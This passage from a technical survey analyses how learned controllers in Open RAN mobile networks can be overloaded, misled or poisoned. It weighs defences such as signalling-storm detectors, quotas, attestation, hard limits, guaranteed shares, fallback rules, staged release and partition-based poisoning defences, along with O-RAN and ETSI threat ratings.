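Learned control often needs more data than a simple rule. A load-balancing rule might use one number per cell, while a model may need several measurements per device and a history of each. If there are $N$ devices, $k$ measurements per device and $\tau$ seconds between reports, the platform has to handle

$$V = \frac{N k}{\tau}$$

values per second. For 500 devices and six measurements, this is 3,000 values per second with one-second reports and 300,000 with reports every 10 ms. An attacker with a botnet can increase $N$ simply by connecting more devices.

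Software-defined networks, in which a central controller sets the rules switches use to forward traffic, have the same problem. Santos and colleagues compare the near-real-time RIC to ONOS, one such controller. A learned detector in such a network may need counters for every traffic flow, so an attacker who opens many short flows creates more features to collect as well as more traffic to carry. A detector that uses only the total traffic on each link avoids this extra collection but has less information to distinguish an attack from a busy period.

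*COSMO* (2026) tested data collection in the slower controller under ordinary load. It added consumers, each requesting data once a second, and measured the extra delay. It concluded that the system could scale with the number of rApps. Because every consumer kept to that rate, the test does not show what would happen if one rApp requested as much data as it could.

Processing the data can take longer than transporting it. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network that checks each device's recent measurements for signs of tampering. It took an average of 7.1 ms to check the reports of 50 devices and 74 ms for 500, or about 0.15 ms per device. That is acceptable for the one-second loop used in the paper's tests. At that rate, checking about 67 devices would use up all of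 a 10 ms loop before the loop's own model ran.

Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore let very time-sensitive xApps bypass the detector and read the raw measurements. This keeps those xApps on time, but the fastest decisions then rely on unchecked measurements. A faster detector they tested needs 0.05 ms per record, which would raise the limit to about 200 devices, but it produces more false alarms.

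### Signalling storms and their detectors

In a *signalling storm*, a device starts many connections to a base station and never completes them. The base station reserves a slot in its connection table for each attempt and waits for the rest of the exchange. Because the device stops before authentication, it doesn't need a valid account.

Giustini and colleagues used one hostile device that made 45.7 connection attempts a second. At that rate, a 16-slot table fills in about 0.35 seconds and a 64-slot table in about 1.4 seconds. *Experimental Validation and Mitigation of RRC Storm Attacks in 5G Cellular Networks* (2026) reports the same kind of failure at about 25 attempts a second, with tables of up to 90 slots. Commercial phones could no longer connect.

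A large enough table would keep room for honest users against one attacker, though several attackers could fill it together. Giustini and colleagues conclude that a larger table only postpones the failure, which is true for the sizes they tested. But the base station releases incomplete connections after a waiting time $T$, so an attacker with a constant rate $\lambda$ can hold at most about $\lambda T$ slots. With a waiting time of 5 seconds, as in the other study, 45.7 attempts a second would occupy about 230 slots.

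These storms exhaust the base station first. They may also overload a detector, depending on how it works. The StormShield xApp built by Giustini and colleagues counts completed and incomplete connections and groups recent attempts by signal strength and approximate distance. A dense group of incomplete attempts probably comes from one device, so the base station rejects further attempts that resemble those in the group. The xApp keeps only a fixed number of recent attempts, so a larger storm should not slow the grouping. The tampering detector described above has no such limit, and its workload would grow if the network reported incomplete connections as extra devices.

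In 12 attack runs per scenario, StormShield blocked attacks within 106.5 ms of their start, with an average accuracy of 97.6%. If an overloaded controller delayed the block by another quarter of a second, the 16-slot table would fill before the block took effect, but the 64-slot table would still be more than a second from full.

The detector also kept a legitimate phone from connecting in 17% to 25% of the runs because the phone's signal resembled the attacker's. When Giustini and colleagues widened the range of signal strengths that counted as similar, this happened in 71% of cases. A narrower range let some attacks through.

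### Late and stale inputs

*RIC-O* (2023) describes a type of request in which a base station suspends a procedure until the controller replies. If the reply does not arrive in time, the base station takes a default action, which usually performs worse. In an overload, the operator therefore loses the benefit of the xApp but the service continues, and the harm depends on how much worse the default action performs.

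A late input can do more damage than a missing one because the model may treat it as current. Suppose a cell's load rises by ten resource blocks per interval, from 50 to 60 to 70, and a forecaster has learned to extend the latest trend. With fresh reports, it correctly predicts 80 for the next interval, while a rule that repeats the latest value predicts 70.

Now suppose the report of 70 gets lost and the database repeats the old value of 60. The load appears flat, so the forecaster predicts 60, the same as the simple rule, and both are wrong by 20. When the next report of 80 arrives, the load appears to have jumped by 20, so the forecaster predicts 100, while the simple rule predicts 80. The true value will be 90, so the forecaster is 10 too high and the rule is 10 too low. The stale data has removed the forecaster's advantage over the rule.

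Data can be repeated without an attack. In one of the COSMO tests, several producers drew on a source that updated only once a second, and consumers sometimes received the same values twice. A model can detect the repetition if it receives a time stamp with each value and its developers have trained it to do so.

Late feedback creates a problem that fixed rules don't have. In the ten-block example, the policy has learned that the splits 8/2, 5/5 and 2/8 earn 0, −3 and −6. It tries 2/8 once, to explore, and then returns to 8/2. Suppose every reward arrives one interval late and the xApp credits it to the latest action. The policy then credits 2/8 with the 0 earned by the earlier 8/2 split, and 8/2 with the −6 earned by 2/8. With the same update as before ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0$), the estimates become

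$$Q(2/8) = -6 + 0.5\,(0+6) = -3, \qquad Q(8/2) = 0 + 0.5\,(-6-0) = -3$$

All three splits now look equally good, although nobody has falsified a measurement or a reward. The policy may keep choosing badly until it has tried the splits again with correctly matched rewards. Labelling each reward with the interval it belongs to prevents this mismatch. The policy can also stop updating when labels are missing, but then it stops adapting to real changes.

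### Radio processing and AI on one graphics processor

In *AI-RAN*, the same computers process radio signals and run AI models, often on the same GPU. The commercial motive is to use spare capacity. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weaver* that 40–85% of a GPU's capacity goes unused when it decodes received data, the heaviest part of radio processing.

Sharing a GPU between radio processing and other workloads can take down the radio network even without an attacker. In *Eunoia*, Wu, Milenković and colleagues (2026) ran a live 5G cell with four emulated devices on an NVIDIA server and started a 70-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU. With nothing to manage the sharing, the language model took up most of the GPU's processing units. Uplink processing exceeded its 3 ms deadline, errors accumulated, and the radio software stalled after 120 seconds.

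They then emulated up to 27 cells and tried fixed divisions of the GPU's 132 processing units. With 108 units for the radio, the uplink worked well but the language model responded slowly. With 52, the language model responded quickly, but uplink throughput fell and delays rose sharply. A fixed division that is safe at the busiest time therefore leaves capacity idle at other times. *Deadline-Driven Hierarchical Agentic Resource Sharing for AI Services and RAN Functions* (2026) criticizes static partitions for the same reason.

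Adjusting the division as traffic changes is difficult because a slot may last only 0.5 ms. The table uses the times Xue and colleagues give for three NVIDIA sharing methods.

| Method | What it separates | Time to change the division | Slots in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Instance GPU | Processing units and memory | About 7 s | 14,000 |
| Multi-Process Service | Processing units, without a guarantee | About 0.3 s | 600 |
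| Green Contexts | Processing units | About 10 µs | Less than one |

The fastest method of sharing a GPU does not separate memory. This may matter for security, because Xue and colleagues found that decoding uses up to 60% of the GPU's memory bandwidth but only about 12% of its arithmetic capacity. They propose sharing the GPU with model training, which mostly needs arithmetic. A hostile application could instead use the memory heavily and slow the radio down, even if it kept to its own processing units. None of the three studies of GPU sharing tested this.

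The controller needs to know how much work the next slot will bring if it is to change the division in time. *ScaleRAN* (Hamard, Leguay and colleagues, 2026) compared a controller that reacts to the last slot's decoding time with others that predict the next slot's. The reactive controller, which adapts the Kubernetes scaling rule described earlier, missed substantially more deadlines, so even a measurement one slot old can be too stale. The best learned predictor met 99.96% of deadlines. At 2,000 slots a second, the remaining 0.04% would be nearly one missed deadline per second, from which the radio can presumably recover by retransmitting.

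Wu and colleagues also use a learned predictor. To keep a safety margin, it estimates a high value for the next slot's demand instead of the average. The whole system adds less than 27 µs per decision. Learning makes the sharing safer in these experiments, but the cell then depends on another model to keep running. Nobody has tested what happens if an attacker causes traffic that the predictor underestimates. Hamard and colleagues removed one possible source of such errors by making the decoder always run its maximum number of passes, so that a noisy signal could not take longer to decode than a clean one.

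Even with a good predictor, the platform cannot take processing units back immediately, because a GPU does not interrupt work once it has started. Hamard and colleagues ran several AI models beside the radio decoder to see which interfered with it. An image classifier that took 6.39 ms per answer did little harm, apparently because it left some processing units free. A 40-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer caused many missed deadlines because it filled its units and held them for longer than a slot. A three-layer network of the same width finished within the slot and caused few problems. A customer could therefore disrupt a cell accidentally by choosing an unsuitable model.

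Their system also relies on each application to call a software library that tells it when to switch to a smaller share, and an attacker could leave out the call. Wu and colleagues' system sets the limits from outside the application, which should make them harder to evade.

### Authorisation, quotas and checks at run time

The admission and access rules described earlier stop an unknown xApp, but the flooding xApp only has to repeat a request that many legitimate xApps are allowed to make. The rules may also be looser than Gajjar and colleagues suggest, since Riggio writes that the specifications do not require rApp packages to be cryptographically signed.

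Limiting requests addresses the flood more directly. The traffic-steering platform in *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks* already filters out duplicate subscriptions before they reach the base station. The filter is meant to avoid collecting the same data twice, but it should also absorb a flood of identical requests. It would not stop requests that differ slightly, so the platform also needs to cap how many subscriptions each application can hold and how quickly it can request new ones. FlexRIC may be more exposed than other controllers because, according to Santos and colleagues, its xApps communicate directly with base stations through a non-standard interface.

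Processor and memory quotas keep one application from taking resources that another on the same machine needs. They are less effective if a request takes little computation to send but much more to process, since an xApp can stay within its own quota while the base station does most of the processing. The base station therefore needs a separate quota for handling subscriptions, so that a flood of requests blocks new subscriptions but leaves the radio running. For rApps, Riggio notes that the specifications leave the degree of isolation largely to platform vendors.

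*Attestation* at run time checks whether an application's code has changed since the operator approved it. In the system that Alimohammadi and colleagues built on FlexRIC, the controller sends the xApp a random number, the xApp computes a digital fingerprint from that number and its own code, and the controller compares the fingerprint with one computed from a trusted copy. After a slower first round, each check took about 0.67 ms per megabyte of code, so an 8.5 MB xApp needs about 6 ms per check, or roughly 0.1% of the time if the check runs every five seconds. The system detected every code injection they tried.

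Inspecting messages from base stations for 100 known attack patterns added an average of 0.13 ms to measurement reports with 50 devices and 1.52 ms with 500. The large message that a base station sends when it first connects took 17 ms to inspect on average, and up to 67 ms. These messages are normally rare, and limiting how often a base station can reconnect would keep it from tying up the inspector with them.

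These two checks add little overhead, but neither would stop a subscription flood like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment. An xApp that was malicious when the operator approved it still matches its trusted copy, and the inspector reads messages coming from base stations, while the flood travels towards them. Alimohammadi and colleagues did not test a flood, and they assume the controller's components are trustworthy.

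## Shared defences, their costs and the standards

Most of the defences described so far work against only one kind of attack. For example, checking reported ranks does not protect against jamming, and decoy signals do not protect against a flood of subscriptions. Operators cannot predict every attack, so they also need measures that limit the damage whichever model fails. The numerical examples below are calculations, not experiments.

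### Limits that a model cannot override

A hard limit is a fixed check between a model's output and the equipment that acts on it. Examples are rescaling transmit powers to 500 mW and capping the number of servers. The check works equally well against a false input, a poisoned model and a software fault, so the operator doesn't need to know what went wrong. However, the check must not rely on data that the attacker can alter.

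An attacker can still do any harm that the limit permits. Limiting how fast a model may change the network reduces this harm by giving the operator time to react. Suppose a city has 1,000 capacity cells, and the energy-saving model may turn off at most 20 of them every 15 minutes. If an attack made the model turn off cells as fast as allowed, it would turn off 80 in the first hour and take over 12 hours to turn off all of them.

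The limit on switching cells off uses more electricity. If 400 cells could go to sleep at once on a normal night, the limit would keep them on for an average of 2.4 hours longer, or 950 cell-hours in total. Turning cells on needs no such limit, since doing so by mistake only wastes power.

### A guaranteed minimum share

Suppose a cell has 100 resource blocks per interval and serves four slices. The scheduler guarantees each slice 15 blocks, and a learned allocator divides the other 40. An attacker who controls one slice and completely misleads the allocator gets that slice's 15 blocks and all 40 that the allocator divides, or 55. An equal share would be 25, so the attacker gains 30 blocks. Without the guarantee, the attacker could take all 100 and gain 75. The guarantee raises the lowest possible Jain fairness index from 0.25 to 0.68.

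More generally, if $n$ slices share a guaranteed fraction $G$ of the capacity equally, the attacker's largest possible gain over an equal share is

$$\left(1 - G\,\frac{n-1}{n}\right) - \frac{1}{n} = (1-G)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Guaranteeing 60% of the capacity therefore removes 60% of the possible gain, however many slices there are.

The guarantee wastes capacity when demand is uneven. If the four slices need 5, 10, 20 and 65 blocks, the first two leave 15 of their reserved blocks idle, and the fourth gets only 50. The scheduler can avoid this by lending idle blocks, but it must be able to take them back quickly. In the flooding simulation by Shi and Sagduyu, a request could hold its blocks for ten slots, so a slice might wait that long to get its own blocks back. The guarantee also leaves the allocator only 40 blocks to optimise, which reduces the benefit of learning.

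Reserving 15 blocks for a slice does not guarantee how much data gets through, because a jammer can still destroy what the slice sends on them, and a device at the edge of the cell gets less data from each block than one near the antenna.

The protection also depends on who holds the guarantee. If 100 devices share the guaranteed 60% equally and an attacker controls 50 of them, the attacker can take 70% of the cell's capacity, made up of half the guaranteed share and all of the remaining 40%. Giving the guarantee to each customer or slice prevents this, but hijacked devices can still starve the other devices in their slice.

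### Fallback to a fixed rule

An operator can replace a learned model with a fixed rule when something looks wrong. This ends the harm that comes from learning, but the operator also loses any benefit the model provided.

In Shi and Sagduyu's flooding results, switching to the myopic rule would gain 130 points during an attack and lose 364 otherwise. Switching in response to an alarm therefore gives a net gain only if at least 74% of alarms are genuine, since $364/(364+130) \approx 0.74$. Falling back to first come, first served instead would have made things worse even during the flood.

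An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can use the fallback to degrade performance. In the same simulation, switching needlessly to the myopic rule would reduce the reward to 20% below normal. The loss could be similar in a commercial network. If learned link adaptation raises throughput by 26%, as BT reported for London, reverting to the conventional method would cut throughput by about a fifth.

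The length of the fallback determines how often the attacker must be active to keep the fallback running. If one second of suspicious activity causes ten minutes of fallback, one second in every ten minutes is enough. If the fallback lasts five seconds, the attacker must be active about a sixth of the time and is easier to find. Limiting the fallback to the affected cell also helps. The operator still needs enough capacity to provide acceptable service under the fixed rule.

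### Measuring who receives what

Counting the allocator's reward separately for each account would have exposed the flood of fake slice requests, because one account in four was receiving 80% of the reward. The total reward concealed the flood.

The count has to come from a source that neither the attacker nor the model controls. A base station can count the blocks it assigns and the data it delivers, and the operator can place its own test devices in a cell to check whether the cell provides the service it reports. These measurements reveal many kinds of capture even when the operator doesn't know the method used. But they don't stop an attack by themselves, and an attacker who spreads the load over many accounts may not stand out.

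The amount of data recorded depends on the level of detail. A cell with 273 blocks and 2,000 slots a second makes up to 546,000 block assignments a second. Adding these up gives one number per device per second, but the totals can hide intermittent attacks such as brief rank inflation. Also recording each device's longest wait would reveal these attacks and add only one more number.

### Staged release of retrained models

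ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, suggests that operators may need a separate test bed to train and evaluate new models, because their networks are critical infrastructure. According to the report, the test bed is enough to evaluate models that finish training before they enter service, but models that keep learning also need continuous evaluation in service.

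After the test bed, the operator can try a new model in a few cells and compare them with cells that keep the old one. The trial has to be large enough to detect the harm. Suppose a cell's daily throughput normally varies with a standard deviation of 10%. In a one-day trial with ten cells, the standard error is about 3%, so a poisoned model that reduces throughput by 3% would probably go unnoticed. With about 45 cells, a 3% loss would equal two standard errors. In a network of 4,500 cells, that trial would expose only 1% of the cells to the new model.

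Such a trial can catch a model that is generally worse, slower or more power-hungry. It will probably miss a backdoor that the attacker activates after the full release, and it will miss unfairness if the operator compares only total throughput. The trial also delays useful updates to the rest of the network. If the trial fails, the operator needs a clean copy of the old model and of the data used to train it.

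### Quarantine and added computation

A detector that bans suspicious devices can take away more service than the attacks it stops. Suppose a cell serves 1,000 devices and five hostile ones reduce everyone else's throughput by 10%. The total loss equals the full service of about 100 devices. A detector that bans all five attackers, but also 1% of honest devices, or about ten, is clearly worth having during an attack. But it also bans about ten honest devices when there is no attack, so it does more harm than good if attacks are under way less than about 10% of the time.

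Slowing suspicious devices to half speed would halve the harm from false alarms, provided it still stopped the attack. A guaranteed minimum share helps because a suspicious device can keep its minimum while losing access to the shared blocks.

An attacker may also try to get a particular victim banned. The storm detector built by Giustini and colleagues sometimes blocked a legitimate phone, and an attacker close to the victim could presumably cause this on purpose.

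Defences also compete for computing power with the functions they protect. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes a security pipeline in which one xApp assesses the risk from each device, another detects misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the response. All three need measurements and processor time from the same platforms as the models they protect, so an attack that increases their workload can delay the network's own decisions.

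### The energy cost of resisting poisoned data

Added computation also uses electricity. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this for *deep partition aggregation*, a defence against poisoned training data. The defence assigns each training example to one of $k$ partitions by hashing only its content. It then trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on every answer.

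One altered example can therefore corrupt at most one vote. If 11 of 15 models vote for the right answer and four for the same wrong one, the attacker must change at least four votes for the wrong answer to win. This protection covers only a handful of altered examples. Larger numbers reach every partition, and only an experiment can show how well the defence works against them.

Losada and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and poisoned between 5% and 40% of the data. The study used no mobile network data. With 15 partitions, accuracy stayed around 80%. The poison caused less than 1% of the targeted images to be misclassified when it made up 15% of the data or less, and 28% when it made up 40%.

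They measured the power use of the process on desktop computers and multiplied it by the running time. With 5% poison, a run with 500 partitions used over 200 watt-hours more than one with 15, which they describe as an increase of more than 10%. If both figures are close to the true values, the run with 15 partitions used about 2 kWh. That is negligible for a model that an operator retrains once a month, but would be substantial for thousands of models retrained every hour.

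The 500-partition version was also nearly useless, with an accuracy of about 50%, because each model had only about 100 training images. Losada and colleagues give no energy figure for a model without the defence, so their result covers only the extra energy used by adding partitions. How much energy the defence itself adds is still unknown.

The measurements also leave out the continuing overhead of running several models for every decision. If one model takes 2 ms, as in the queue example, 15 models in sequence take 30 ms, three times the length of the shortest near-real-time loop. Losada and colleagues acknowledge that few defences against poisoning respond quickly enough for such loops.

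They also warn that an attacker could look for attacks that maximise a defence's energy use. Adding more poison would probably not do this, since they found no clear relation between the amount of poison and the energy used, but provoking the operator into retraining more often might.

### Threats in the O-RAN documents

*O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), from the industry body that writes the O-RAN specifications, the O-RAN ALLIANCE, covers both denial of service and unfair treatment of subscribers through learned models. The ALLIANCE classes the report as informative, so it is not binding.

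It scores the severity and likelihood of each threat from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. A product of 6 or 9 is a high risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 1 or 2 is low.

| Threat | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated outputs that deny service | High | Medium | High |
| Manipulated outputs that treat subscribers unfairly | High | Medium | High |
| Manipulated feedback to a model in service | High | Medium | High |
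| Tampering with a model's inputs in either RIC | High | Medium | High |
| Small changes to inputs that mislead a deployed model | High | Low | Medium |
| Inputs that maximise energy use or computing time | High | Low | Medium |
| Flooding of the radio link through connected devices | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. Tampering with a model's inputs and adding small changes to them are largely the same attack, but one is rated high risk and the other medium. The only stated difference is that the first needs "sophistication" and the second "high sophistication".

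The severity scale also fits these attacks poorly. For availability, an interruption is rated high if it lasts days or weeks and low if it lasts seconds or minutes. A device that repeatedly starves its neighbours for 50 ms can make their service unusable all day without ever causing a recognisable interruption. Unfairness has no scale of its own, so the ALLIANCE rates it as a loss of integrity.

The ALLIANCE considers damaging attacks less likely than spying because operators detect damage quickly. That assumption is reasonable for an outage, but much less so for a flood of requests that makes the allocator's performance figures look better.

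### Requirements and advice

In a 2026 summary of its security work, the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists the measures it considers mandatory for AI, though the binding rules are in a separate specification. The measures include model integrity, access control, prevention of data poisoning, adversarial training, distillation, retraining and model ensembles. Outside the AI category, the list requires alarms for abnormal resource use and distributed denial-of-service attacks. It also requires suppliers to sign their applications, which conflicts with Riggio's statement that the specifications do not require signatures on rApp packages.

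Most of the AI measures make a model harder to mislead or steal. The summary does not list a minimum share for each user, a fallback rule or a deadline for decisions. It does list "energy and latency obfuscation", but hiding how much energy a model uses does not limit how much an attacker can make it use. The alarms for abnormal resource use come closest to protecting availability, though they would need to cover individual devices to show who was receiving too much.

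Testing is at an earlier stage. For 2026, the ALLIANCE planned security test schemes for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management platform that contains the non-real-time RIC. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* (2026) includes the scheme for the radio unit. The plan does not include the near-real-time RIC, where much of the research places the attacked model. The ALLIANCE also says that specifications are still needed for backup capabilities, which an operator must have to restore a clean model.

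*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes another O-RAN report, on AI security, which bases its threats on a top-ten list from OWASP, a software-security organisation. None of the ten categories specifically covers inputs that make a model slow or power-hungry, but O-RAN's general threat model covers such inputs separately.

ETSI's report on AI in telecoms is also advisory. One attacker goal it defines is *availability breakdown*, the degrading of a model's performance while it is in service. This definition fits a model that makes wrong decisions better than one that gives correct answers too late. ETSI also warns that sending large models to phones over the control plane could leave less capacity for the signalling that keeps devices connected. An operator could therefore overload its own network by distributing a model update, even without an attacker.

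ETSI republishes O-RAN's documents too, but with a delay. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), published in June 2025, reproduces version 3, from March 2024. Its section on machine learning is about one page long, compared with nine pages in version 5, which O-RAN completed in December 2024. O-RAN had reached version 8 by February 2026. An operator that follows the ETSI edition would miss most of the threats in the table above.

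A separate partnership, 3GPP, writes the main 5G standards. ETSI expects to align its AI work with three 3GPP groups, including the security group SA3. The O-RAN threat model mentions a 3GPP proposal to use digital signatures so that a device can check that a base station is genuine. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, 3GPP had not agreed on the proposal by the end of 2024. Signatures would help against a rogue station, but not against a genuine cell that reports false measurements.

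### Ranking attacks by feasibility

O-RAN's scores cover broad types of threat. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, Sanon, Sant and Schotten instead rank specific methods of attacking a model. *Realistic* attacks are practical enough to justify a more robust model. *Solvable* attacks are also practical, but existing measures such as query limits can stop them. *Unrealistic* attacks are unlikely without negligence, and *impractical* ones require too many resources from the attacker.

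They rate five methods as realistic, including universal perturbations, the reusable changes that Gajjar and colleagues used against the energy-saving rApp. The ranking lists all five as white-box attacks, although the same paper calls white-box attacks the least practical kind. Gajjar and colleagues provide better evidence that universal perturbations are realistic, since their attack succeeded without knowledge of the model's structure. But they still needed permission to alter the model's inputs, and the ranking takes little account of how an attacker would get such access. It also omits false ranks and fake service requests, which may be easier because they need only a device.

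Sanon and colleagues argue that robust models are often not worth using. In an example they cite, an ordinary model is 95% accurate on benign inputs, and 1% of inputs are adversarial. If every adversarial input succeeds, the model is right $0.95 \times 0.99 = 94.05\%$ of the time, so a robust model has to be at least that accurate to be worth using.

This assumes that every error does equal damage. Suppose an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as other errors, for example because it turns off a busy cell. The ordinary model's expected harm is then $0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.1495$. A robust model with error rate $e$ on all inputs has an expected harm of $1.09e$, so it does less expected harm if $e$ is below 13.7%, which means an accuracy above about 86%.

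Sanon and colleagues estimate that a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as many resources to train as an ordinary one. That would rule out robust training for many large models, but it matters less for power-allocation networks with only thousands of parameters.

Other work rates the risk for each use separately. *Adversarial machine learning threat analysis and remediation* (2025) provides a method and a tool for assessing a particular O-RAN application. Kumar's thesis, *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (2024), written with Nokia, proposes a framework for the radio network because general methods miss weaknesses specific to AI. Separate ratings make sense because the same false input may waste a little power in one application and turn off a busy cell in another.

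### Evidence from live networks

All these ratings rely heavily on judgement. *Attacking O-RAN Interfaces* reports that 60% of the O-RAN risks found by 2024 concerned denial of service or degraded performance, but these are possible problems, not incidents. The experiments on mobile networks described earlier used simulations, recorded data, emulators or laboratory equipment, and none attacked a learned function in an operator's live network.

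Sanon and colleagues point out that the impact of such attacks is hard to judge because deployment is limited and real-world data is lacking. The operators whom Apruzzese and colleagues interviewed considered several attacks feasible, but that does not show how often anyone tries them or how much damage they would do.

Public incident reports would not settle the question either, because an operator that records only total throughput could easily mistake an attack for congestion, a faulty phone or a poorly trained model. To tell these apart, the operator would need to record the model's inputs, its decisions and who received which resources.
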